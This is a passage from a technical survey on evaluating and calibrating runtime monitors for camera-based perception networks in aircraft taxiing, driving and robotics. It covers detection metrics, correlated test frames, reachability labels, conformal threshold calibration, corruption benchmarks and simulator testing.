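Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate as long as the mix of frames within each group stays the same. An engineer can therefore measure both on a test set with many violations and use the formula to calculate the precision in operation. Precision measured directly on such a test set would be much too high. Accuracy, the share of all frames that the monitor judges correctly, is even more misleading, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9% in this example.

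### Measures that cover many thresholds

When the monitor is meant to detect violations rather than novel images, the AUROC is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random harmless frame. It does not depend on the threshold or the base rate. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, warns that the AUROC does not reflect precision when one group is rare. The monitor in the example above has an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

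The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. One monitor might give its highest scores to 60% of the violations and score the rest no differently from harmless frames. Another might have normally distributed scores for both violations and harmless frames. Both can have an AUROC of 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches 60% of violations and the second catches 3%.

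The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance if half of the test frames are violations, but excellent if 0.1% are. AUPRC values from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the AUPRC is not generally better than the AUROC when one group is much larger than the other, contrary to the common advice that Ferreira and colleagues repeat. They also show that the AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more frequent. For taxiing, it could reward a monitor more for improving on early-morning frames, which have many violations, than for improving equally on crossing frames, which have fewer.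 Precision still matters, but an engineer can report it directly at the intended recall and the expected base rate.

The false-alarm rate at 95% recall is measured at the threshold where the monitor catches 95% of violations. It depends heavily on the few violations that are hardest to detect. With 40 violations in the test set, the monitor has to catch 38, so one odd frame can change the result a great deal. The threshold is also set using the test labels, which an engineer does not have when choosing a threshold for deployment. Papers differ in which group the 95% refers to. Those on foreign images usually let 95% of the familiar images pass and report the share of foreign images missed, as in the Vendi score results above.

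### Measures that need no bound

Spearman's rank correlation avoids the choice of a bound. It ranks n frames once by score and once by perception error, and with no ties it equals

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n (n² − 1) )

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of frame i. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical. The weakness is that harmless frames usually make up most of the data, and their order has no effect on safety. Imagine 10,000 frames, of which the 100 with the largest errors are violations. A score that orders the other 9,900 perfectly but gives the violations the lowest scores of all still has a correlation of 0.94. Its AUROC is 0.

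A risk-coverage curve plots the average error, or the violation rate, of the frames a monitor keeps against the share of frames it keeps. The monitor rejects the frames with the highest scores first. In the earlier example with 208 violations in 10,000 frames, the violation rate with no monitor is 2.08%. Rejecting the most novel 4% of frames lowers it to 1.31%, and rejecting the 4% from the kinds of frame with the highest chance of a violation lowers it to about 0.92%. A monitor that identified violations perfectly could lower the rate to zero by rejecting only those 208 frames.

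The curve does not penalize rejected frames, although each one requires a fallback. A more accurate network also lowers the whole curve, even if the score is no better than chance. If the curve shows average error, it can hide a few very large errors. For tasks like steering, Ferreira and colleagues mention the simpler option of comparing the mean squared error of the accepted and rejected images.

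### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system: safety gain (the benefit to safety), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the loss of performance). Their examples show that the choice of evaluation method changes how good a monitor appears. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a driving monitor and counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

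Dario and colleagues simplify the measures for single images, so that each becomes a share of all n images:

- safety gain = (violations with an alarm) / n
- residual hazard = (violations without an alarm) / n
- availability cost = (harmless images with an alarm) / n

The first two add up to the base rate. Recall is the safety gain divided by the base rate, and precision is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost.

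All three are shares of all images, so they change with the base rate even if the monitor does not. Dario and colleagues tested a monitor based on brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density on landing images with added noise. Its availability cost was 0.679 at the lowest noise level and 0.184 at the highest, although it rejected nearly every image at the lowest level and all of them at the highest. Availability cost fell because the runway detector got worse, which left fewer correct results for the monitor to reject. The residual hazard was zero at both levels, as it would be for any monitor that always raises an alarm.

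### Correlated frames

Error bars usually assume independent frames, but neighbouring frames from one run are nearly copies of each other. If every run contributes m frames and the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same run is ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / ( 1 + (m − 1) ρ )

independent ones. For example, a monitor catches 90% of 1,000 violations, which come from 20 runs of 50 violations each. Treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±2 percentage points. With ρ = 0.9, the 1,000 frames are worth about 22, and the margin is about ±12 points. More frames from the same 20 runs would barely reduce it.

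Separate photographs of the same place have this problem too. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 images of 79 runways, or 28 per runway, and it made errors on 20.2% of them. The margin of error is ±1.7 points if the images are independent. If the correlation within each runway were 0.3, which is only a guess, the margin would be ±5 points. They kept all images of a runway together when they split their training images into training and validation sets, because a random split would have put near-duplicates in both.

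The usual remedy is to resample whole runs. The engineer draws 20 runs at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and computes the recall. After doing this a thousand times, the engineer reports the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two monitors, the engineer should compute the difference in their recall on each resampled set, because both face the same difficult runs.

### Error labels and failure labels

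Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, argue that perception error is a poor basis for labels, because a controller may cope with a large error in one state while a small error in another takes the plane off the runway. They instead label each frame by what happens to the plane afterwards.

Their labels come from a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the plane leaves the runway within a fixed time T under its own network and controller. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the runway edge, negative once the plane is off the runway. The value of a starting state x is then

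V(x) = min l( x(τ) ) over all times τ from 0 to T

where x(τ) is the state that the plane reaches after time τ. If V(x) ≤ 0, the state is in the tube, and the image taken there counts as a failure.

Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a separate run from every starting state would take 67.5 days for one runway. They instead rendered one image at each point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of states, covering distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading. They recorded the steering command at each point and solved an equation for V over the grid. The whole process took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates V for several times of day and cloud conditions at once.

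The resulting labels differed in both directions from error labels, which marked a frame as a failure if the perception error exceeded 0.45. The plane taxied normally from one state with a large error and left the runway from another with a small error. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 did not remove the mismatch. Neither the SCOD score nor disagreement among five networks matched the tube well, although SCOD came closer.

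Like Gupta and colleagues before them, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a classifier on the reachability labels, using 240,000 morning and night images of three runways. They tested it on 120,000 evening images of those runways and two new ones. On average, the classifier recognised 98.0% of the failure images and labelled 94.3% of all images correctly. They also tested a fallback that slowed the plane by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image, which reduced the share of starting states from which the plane left the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Gupta and colleagues had reached 18.24% with an earlier version.

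These numbers show that a classifier can learn the reachability labels, but not how much worse error labels would have been. The evidence against error labels consists of maps of the state space and one example run in each direction. Both papers state that a detector trained on error labels had the same weakness, but they omit its results "for brevity". Chakraborty and Bansal had also noticed a "striking resemblance" between the tube and a map of the network's errors 160 m along the runway.

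Some of the disagreement is probably because the error label covers one frame, while the reachability label covers the next several seconds. The error may be small in the first frame and large two seconds later. If the bound comes from a valid proof and the run starts in a state that the proof covers, the plane can leave the runway only after at least one violation. Labelling whole runs by their first violation would therefore remove this kind of mismatch, though harmless violations would remain.

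A frame can get a failure label even when the perception error is zero, because near the runway edge the plane may be unable to turn in time whatever the network does. Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an ideal network that always estimates the state perfectly, and it was smaller but not empty. Many of the images that the classifier flagged showed the runway edge close by. Failure labels also depend on the horizon T. A plane that drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s takes 20 seconds to cover the 10 m to the edge, so its starting state counts as safe with the 10-second horizon that Chakraborty and colleagues used. An engineer who changes the controller or the taxiing speed has to recompute the tube to update failure labels, but labels based on perception error only require comparing the recorded errors with the new bound.

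The strongest reason to keep the error label is that the safety proof depends on the error bound. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) shows how a controller uses this bound. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short path and carries out its first step. The planner leaves a margin for perception error, so the true state must be within a known distance of the estimate whenever the monitor raises no alarm, and a failure label doesn't provide that distance.

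In the paper's simulations of a quadrotor landing, a perfect monitor reported every error outside the bound. One planner assumed the bound always held, and it crashed when perception failed at the tenth time step. The proposed planner, which kept an escape path open at every step, aborted the landing and flew away. A third planner had a fallback but did not adjust its normal flight to keep the escape path open, so it had to crash-land.

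Closed-loop tests still help identify which violations matter. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded images had missed. In a simulator, an engineer can record the perception error on every frame and whether the plane stayed on the runway, then report how many violations missed by the monitor led to an accident.

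## Choosing the alarm threshold and limiting missed violations

Most engineers set a monitor's alarm threshold using familiar frames alone.

### Thresholds from familiar frames

The engineer computes the score on familiar frames and sets the threshold at the 95th or 99th percentile, so that 95% or 99% of those frames pass. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) sets its threshold this way, at a quantile of the scores on a calibration set of familiar images. Frames that were not in the training set are better for this purpose. A score fitted to the training frames tends to be lower on them than on new frames of the same kind, so a threshold based on training frames raises more alarms than intended.

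This rule fixes the alarm rate on familiar frames without using any perception errors, so it doesn't limit the share of missed violations. Suppose the scores of harmless frames follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the scores of violations follow the same distribution shifted upwards.

| Upward shift of the violations' scores | Violations missed if 95% of harmless frames pass | Violations missed if 99% pass |
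|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 0 | 95% | 99% |

An engineer who has only familiar frames without error labels cannot tell which row applies.

### Tuning on labelled errors

With labelled errors, an engineer can try every possible threshold and keep the one that works best. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on the share of errors in the tuning data, so maximizing it can produce a useless threshold. If 90% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors and flags half of the correct images has an F1 of only 0.92. Maximizing F1 would therefore select the monitor that flags everything.

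Dang, Delmas and colleagues (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024) ran into this problem in a large study of threshold selection. They tested four scores (Mahalanobis distance, boxes around the activations, maximum softmax probability and energy) on six image classifiers, for a total of 24 monitors. They tested each monitor on nine threats: three collections of foreign images, three corruptions (brightening, blur and coarse pixels) and three kinds of adversarial attack. In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold with the best F1 rejected every test image.

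One remedy repeated images from the smaller group until errors made up roughly half of the tuning data. The other replaced F1 with the g-mean, √(recall × share of correct images passed), which is zero for a monitor that flags everything. F1 on the balanced data gave higher recall than the g-mean but more false alarms. The g-mean threshold, in turn, had higher recall and more false alarms than the conventional threshold that passes 95% of correct predictions.

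The main question of the study was whether an engineer can prepare for an unforeseen threat by tuning on others. Dang and colleagues compared four sets of tuning data:

- familiar images only, including the few that the classifier gets wrong
- familiar images and the threat that the monitor will face
- familiar images and the other eight threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

Dang and colleagues then tested each threshold on new images of the familiar kind mixed with one threat. Tuning on that threat worked best, and adding the other eight threats to the tuning data did not make up for leaving it out. Adding them also made the threshold worse when the right threat was already included, because it became one of many. For an engineer who doesn't know the threat, they recommend tuning the g-mean on familiar images alone.

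One of their examples shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, the score was the Mahalanobis distance and the threat was an adversarial attack. Only the threshold changed between the rows below, so the score's AUROC was 0.848 in all of them. Each cell gives the share of errors caught, then the share of correct images passed.

| Tuning data | Best balanced F1 | Best g-mean |
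|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 97%, 55% | 91%, 68% |
| Familiar images and this attack | 91%, 68% | 88%, 71% |
| Familiar images and the other eight threats | 94%, 65% | 61%, 84% |

The lowest recall, 61%, came from the broader tuning set. Some of the other threats produced very unusual-looking images that the classifier still got right. The g-mean search raised the threshold so that these images wouldn't trigger alarms, and the monitor then missed many errors on the attacked images, whose scores were less extreme.

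The study compares tuning sets mostly by their average rank, which shows their order more clearly than the size of the differences between them. Its statistical tests treat 216 cases as independent, although they all use the same six classifiers. The classifiers all work on small images, so the result may differ for a network that estimates a position.

When an engineer can name the likely corruption, software can tune the monitor. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that optimises 19 kinds of monitor for a chosen type of novel image. It can, for example, maximise the detection of blurry images while still judging at least 70% of familiar images correctly. The best monitor depends heavily on the type of image. In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, the GradNorm score had the highest AUROC of any monitor for images with added noise (0.89) and the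 lowest for images with inverted colours (0.00). These figures measure how well a monitor detects altered images, whether or not the network got them wrong.

### Calibrating on the first violation of each run

Tuning a threshold to do well on past data doesn't guarantee how it will perform on the next run. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone adapt a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses the ranks of past scores to derive guarantees about new ones.

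1. Run the vehicle many times in the conditions it will meet, and record its true state, the network's estimate and the novelty score on every frame.
2. In each run, find the first frame whose error lies outside the bound and keep its score. Runs without a violation contribute nothing. Call the number of kept scores n.
3. Choose a risk level δ.
4. In operation, count on every frame how many of the n kept scores are higher than the live score, add one and divide by n + 1. Raise an alarm if the result is at most 1 − δ. If the live score equals some kept scores, break the ties at random.

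In other words, the monitor stays silent only if the live score would be among the lowest of the kept scores.

Keeping one score per run avoids the problem of correlated frames, since separate runs can be independent. The score kept is the one from the first violation, because that violation breaks the safety proof.

If a run would contain a violation, the probability that the monitor stays silent up to and including the first one is at most

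δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where D measures how much the first violations in operation differ from those in the calibration runs.

With 49 kept scores and δ = 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm when at most 44 of the kept scores are higher than the live score, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest kept score. If D is zero, the bound is 0.1 + 1/50, or 12%.

The bound follows from symmetry. If the new violation comes from the same distribution as the 49 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/50, or 10%. The bound is two percentage points higher to allow for rounding. With 45 kept scores, for example, the threshold is still the fifth-lowest score, and the probability of a miss is 5/46, or 10.9%.

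To keep the whole bound at 10%, the engineer sets δ to 0.1 − 1/50 = 0.08, which moves the threshold to the fourth-lowest score. This correction requires at least 10 violations for a bound of 10%, 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. With fewer, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the bound. If one run in twenty contains a violation, collecting 100 violations takes about 2,000 runs.

The number of violations needed for calibration does not depend on the size of the perception network, so calibration needs much less data than retraining. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on simulated taxiing, which a later section describes.

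### High recall from a useless score

The guarantee holds regardless of the score's quality. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, on average 90% of all frames would score above the fifth-lowest of the 49 kept scores. The monitor would then catch 90% of violations because it would raise an alarm on 90% of frames, and the vehicle would hardly ever leave its fallback mode.

In the example with normal distributions, a threshold that catches 90% of violations also flags 4% of harmless frames when the violations' scores are shifted by 3, 61% when they are shifted by 1, and 90% when they are not shifted. The percentile rule fixes the false-alarm rate and conformal calibration fixes the miss rate. In both cases, the other rate depends on the score. Neither method improves how well the score separates violations from harmless frames.

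The 12% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. If a set happens to contain only violations with high scores, the threshold will be too high for as long as the monitor is in use. With 49 violations and the threshold set at the fifth-lowest score, there is a 12% chance that the monitor's true miss rate is above 15%.

An engineer can guard against this with a stricter rule, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which aims to control how often a camera-based fire alarm misses an image, lists the algorithm among its forerunners. The algorithm also sets the threshold at one of the sorted scores, but it chooses which one so that the true miss rate stays below the limit with high probability. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 10%, an engineer with 49 violations has to use the second-lowest score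 instead of the fifth-lowest, and so accept more false alarms.

### Averages over conditions

The bound covers all runs together, so a monitor can meet it while failing in one condition. Suppose 40 of the 49 violations occurred in rain and nine at dusk, and the five lowest scores all come from dusk frames. The monitor then catches nearly every violation in rain but misses about half of those at dusk.

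Calibrating separately for dusk would fix this in principle, but nine violations are too few for a 10% bound, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm on every dusk frame. The engineer would also need a reliable way to detect dusk at runtime.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured what happens when a threshold with a statistical guarantee is used unchanged at another distance, in other weather or on another dataset. Their detector uses four separately trained networks to find cars in laser scans of the road. It rejects a detection when the networks' outputs differ too much or their confidence is too low. Patel and Jung chose each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed below a limit.

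A threshold chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit let through 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. The score separated right from wrong detections no worse in rain (AUROC 0.856) than in clear weather (0.844), and the threshold rejected nearly the same share of the wrong ones. But wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections, and they were spread differently over the frames.

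A limit on the miss rate would probably have held in this case, because it does not depend on how often errors occur. It fails when the errors themselves change, for example when new errors have lower scores. The score also separated correct from incorrect detections less well at far distance than at near distance.

The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after the move did so by also rejecting most correct detections, accepting at most 29% of them.

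Correlated frames make this evidence shakier than it looks. When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of their 240 tests showed either that the limit held or that it did not. When they counted whole recordings instead, only five did. Even if no detection is ever wrong, showing with probability of error δ′ that the share is at most α takes at least

ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings. With their test level of δ′ = 0.025 and a limit of 1%, that is 368 recordings for each condition. The validation part of nuScenes, one of their two driving datasets, has 150, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

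### The term for unforeseen conditions

In the bound of Sinha and colleagues, D accounts for such changes of condition. It is the total variation distance between two distributions of the true state, the estimate and the score at the first violation, one for calibration and one for operation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

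D is zero when calibration and deployment have the same mix of environments and the engineer collects the calibration runs with the deployed controller, using a supervisor that knows the true state and triggers the fallback at the first violation. The controller matters because it affects where the vehicle goes and therefore which frames it records.

Suppose snow, which never fell during calibration, causes 30% of the violations in operation, and all of these have scores below any seen in calibration. The other 70% have the same score distribution as before. D is then 0.3, and the bound rises from 12% to 42%. The actual miss rate is 37%, because the monitor misses all the violations in snow and a tenth of the rest. If the snow scores were instead higher than any seen in calibration, the monitor would catch all the violations in snow and the miss rate would fall to 7%, but D would still be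 0.3 and the bound 42%.

An engineer cannot calculate D in advance, because it depends on violations that have not happened yet. Sinha and colleagues state that D cannot be bounded tightly without further assumptions. They intend the method for a system about to enter a new but known setting where the engineer can do some trial runs first, such as an aircraft trained on American runways that will operate in Europe. The bound gives no usable number for weather that nobody anticipated.

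### Calibrated monitors from 2025 and 2026

Most recent calibrated monitors for robots bound false alarms instead of misses, because successful runs are much easier to collect than failures. *SAFE* (2025) is a failure detector for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It uses the scores of successful runs to set a threshold that changes over the course of a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does the same for a similar detector. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the probability that a successful run ever crosses the threshold is at most a chosen value α.

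This is the percentile rule applied to whole runs, and it also gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses. The false-alarm guarantee can fail too. For SAFE, calibration and test scores may come from different distributions, so the false-alarm rate can differ from α.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same kind of bound and also calibrates on the scores of complete runs. Small departures from the procedure can weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for a small calibration set and treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 successful runs and a target of 5%, the correct threshold is the highest of the 20 runs' peak scores. Without the correction, it could be the second-highest, which a new successful run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding. *ReAP* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two separately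 calibrated scores crosses its threshold, so if each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, used conformal calibration to set a threshold for recall and compared it with the best-F1 threshold on the same score. The monitor had to recognise when a simulated car had reached a goal. Its score was the distance between a network's features for the current image and its features for an image of the goal. Calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The loss of precision was modest, but the score was good to begin with, and recognising a known place is easier than recognising an error.

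A score attached to each detected object cannot warn of an object that the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for object detectors and finds that their guarantees cover missed objects only if the engineer calibrates the detector's own confidence threshold with a measure of recall, or if the method enlarges the predicted boxes until they cover the missed objects. Enlarging boxes fails on an image with no predicted boxes. For this reason, two of the three detectors in a study of railway signals could not reach the target.

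Calibration can also restrict the controller without raising an alarm. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, applied this to a simulated taxiing task with a small wheeled robot in place of the plane. They divided the robot's possible positions and headings into 15 states. For each image, the calibrated network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the robot may take only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

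Raising that probability made the plane less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also made the sets larger, so the plane got stuck more often because no action was safe in every state in the set. The 95% applies to images like those in the calibration data, which came from random positions on the taxiway, but a plane that follows the restricted controller sees a different mix of images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the restricted controller and repeating the process, but leave it to future work to show that this restores the guarantee.

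*ATOM-CBF* (2025), a method for keeping a vehicle safe when its sensor data are unlike the training data, avoids conformal quantiles on the grounds that their guarantees would be invalid on such data. Instead, it sets the controller's level of caution based on the largest ratio of actual error to estimated uncertainty in the calibration data. This ratio is very sensitive to outliers. When the calibration data included them, the controller became so cautious that the vehicle rarely reached its goal.

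## Corrupted images and simulator weather as test data

Setting a threshold and testing a monitor both require frames with violations, but ordinary recordings contain few. Engineers therefore usually produce unusual frames by altering recorded images or changing the conditions in a simulator. How they make these frames strongly affects the monitor's measured performance.

### Corruption suites

The best-known set of corrupted images comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted copies of the validation set.

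| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a camera moving quickly or rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice crystals on the lens, fog, strong daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Unusual lighting, stretched image regions, enlarged small images, file compression |

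A program makes all of these changes, and for fog it generates a different pattern for every image. Each altered image keeps the original's label, so nobody has to label it again. For a taxiing network, changes in noise and brightness leave the plane's recorded position valid. Elastic distortion is riskier because it can shift the centreline in the image, so that the recorded position no longer matches.

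Hendrycks and Dietterich built the suite to compare classifiers. For each corruption c, they add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older classifier:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes the corruptions comparable, since fog, for instance, tends to hide an object more than brightening does. ResNet-50 scores 57% on brightness and 89% on frosted glass, so it makes almost as many errors as AlexNet on the frosted-glass images.

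Researchers who study novelty scores have since used these images as examples of novel inputs. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) trains its models on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and treats 19 corruptions at five severities as 95 separate novel datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and a classifier probably does nearly as well on the negligible corruptions as on the originals. A detector that flags those images gets credit for finding novelty, but if it were used to predict errors, most of those flags would be false alarms.

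Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and mud or rain spatter on the lens. They warn that fitting a network to the 15 test corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. For the same reason, it makes sense to tune an alarm threshold on the extra corruptions rather than the test ones.

### No severity marks the start of novelty

A test that divides images into familiar and novel ones needs a cut-off. In the brightness series of Guérin and colleagues, accuracy falls at each step, from 93.7% at factor 1 to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at factors 2, 3 and 4, so any cut-off is arbitrary.

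Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images at each of the four levels, and a novelty detector flags exactly the images that count as novel. The table shows how well its flags would predict errors.

| Images that count as novel | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 2 and above | 95% | 65% | 42% |
| Factor 3 and above | 80% | 35% | 53% |
| Factor 4 only | 47% | 14% | 62% |

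The accuracy figures give no reason to choose one of these rows over the others. Accuracy drops most steeply between factors 2 and 3, but at factor 3 the classifier is still right on more than half the images. Individual images don't always follow the overall decline either. The classifier got one frog wrong at its original brightness and still recognised a cat at factor 4. Guérin and colleagues needed a single level for their own experiments and used factor 3.

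Labelling each image by whether the network gets it wrong removes the need for a cut-off, but the choice of severities still affects the result. For example, a score that measures only the brightening factor has an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.65 when half the images are original and half are brightened by a factor of 2, and 0.81 when the brightened half uses a factor of 4.

### Sampling conditions in a simulator

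A simulator changes the scene before the camera captures it, so lowering the sun also lengthens the shadows. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test conditions from an engineer's description and records how each run ends. Their description had six parameters.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side |
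| Starting position along the runway | First 2,000 m |
| Starting heading | Up to 30 degrees to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, all times equally likely |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

The description also rules out impossible combinations, such as rain from a clear sky. For each run, VerifAI computed a number that is positive if the plane met the requirement and negative if it did not, and is further from zero when the margin is larger. Plotting this number against each parameter revealed the failures in the early morning and at the runway crossing described earlier.

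At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, because the network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. When the researchers repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared.

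No corruption in the standard suite adds a shadow, so an engineer who brightened, blurred and fogged noon frames would not have found this failure. The frames that cause it are bright and sharp, so a monitor that looks for degraded images would probably not flag them.

The failure rates from such a study hold only for the chosen mix of conditions. Here, a third of the runs had rain and dawn was as common as noon, which may not match any real airport. Engineers can also skew the mix to find more failures. Fremont and colleagues used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards conditions where earlier runs failed. For one retrained network, after about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned a probability of about 79% to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, a stretch that makes up only 10% of the runway in the original description.

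Failures collected this way are useful for measuring recall at the crossing, but not precision, because they are far more common than in the original mix. The engineer can correct for this by weighting each run by its probability in the original mix divided by its probability in the skewed one. A run that starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m then counts as 0.10/0.79, or about 0.13 of a run. About 70% of the runway received only around 1% of the probability, so a run from there counts as about 70 runs. Of 1,200 runs drawn from the skewed mix, only about 12 would start in that part of the runway, which is too few for a reliable false-alarm rate.

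### Pooling clear and foggy frames

Researchers often combine frames from several conditions into one test set and report one AUROC. Suppose a test set has 1,000 clear frames, of which 5% are violations, and 1,000 foggy frames, of which 60% are. The detector responds only to fog, so it gives all foggy frames one score and all clear frames a lower one.

| Frames | Violations | Harmless frames | AUROC |
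|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 950 | 0.50 |
| Foggy | 600 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 650 | 1,350 | 0.81 |

Flagging every foggy frame catches 600 of 650 violations (92%) and flags 400 of 1,350 harmless frames (30%). For a score with only two values, these rates give a pooled AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.30)/2 = 0.81. All foggy frames have the same score, as do all clear frames, so the detector does no better than chance within either condition. The pooled AUROC is high because two-thirds of the pairs it compares consist of one clear and one foggy frame.

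Detecting fog is still useful when fog raises the violation rate from 5% to 60%, and the pooled 0.81 reflects that, but a visibility sensor at the airport would give the same information. Used as an alarm, this detector would stop the plane in any fog, including on the 400 foggy frames with accurate estimates, and would miss all 50 violations in clear weather.

The detector's pooled AUROC also depends on the share of foggy frames in the test set. If 1% of the frames were foggy instead of half, with the same violation rates in fog and in clear weather, it would be 0.55, because most violations would then occur in clear weather, where the detector does no better than chance.

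Pooling can also make a good score look bad if the score is lower in fog, as reconstruction error can be. In the extreme case where every foggy frame scores below every clear one, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 within both fog and clear weather would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.32. Setting a separate threshold for each condition would solve this, but an engineer who saw only the pooled figure would not know to do so.

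Researchers should therefore report both the AUROC on the pool, with each condition's share of frames and violation rate, and the AUROC within each condition. For corruption suites, the second means a separate AUROC for each corruption at each severity.

### Changes that are too easy or too subtle

Independent noise is easy to detect because it affects every pixel. Suppose neighbouring pixels on a smooth road typically differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each pixel makes the average squared difference 33 times as large, so almost any monitor that responds to fine texture will detect it. But the perception network may still average out the noise and estimate the position correctly. This happened in the landing tests by Dario and colleagues, where most of the images the monitor rejected at the lowest noise level were harmless.

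Severe corruption can remove the information the task requires. Suppose the asphalt has a pixel value of 90 and the centreline a value of 200, on a scale that ends at 255. Doubling the brightness gives 180 and 255, so the line is still visible. Tripling it gives 255 for both, so the line disappears and no network could use it to work out the plane's position. Violations on such frames are nearly certain and easy to predict, since the image is almost white. If a test set contains many of them, a high recall mostly means that the monitor recognises unusable images. Classification labels also become doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog in one of their brightest images should still count as a dog.

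Other changes could harm the estimate while barely affecting the overall image. In the earlier autoencoder example, the centreline covered 150 of 9,600 pixels and was 0.4 brighter than the road. If it fades completely, the frame's average brightness falls by 0.006, less than two levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Worn paint is common on real runways, but standard corruption suites include nothing like it. Another runway may have similar overall brightness and contrast but markings of a different width or colour.

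A simulator can produce some of these changes if its designers included them. Fremont and colleagues noticed, for instance, that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so their tests included no light rain.

Rendered frames also differ from photographs in texture, noise and fine detail. A monitor fitted to real frames may flag every rendered frame for this reason alone, so a threshold chosen in the simulator may not suit a real camera. Driving simulators used to test lane keeping have the same limitation.

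### Synthetic and real shifts compared

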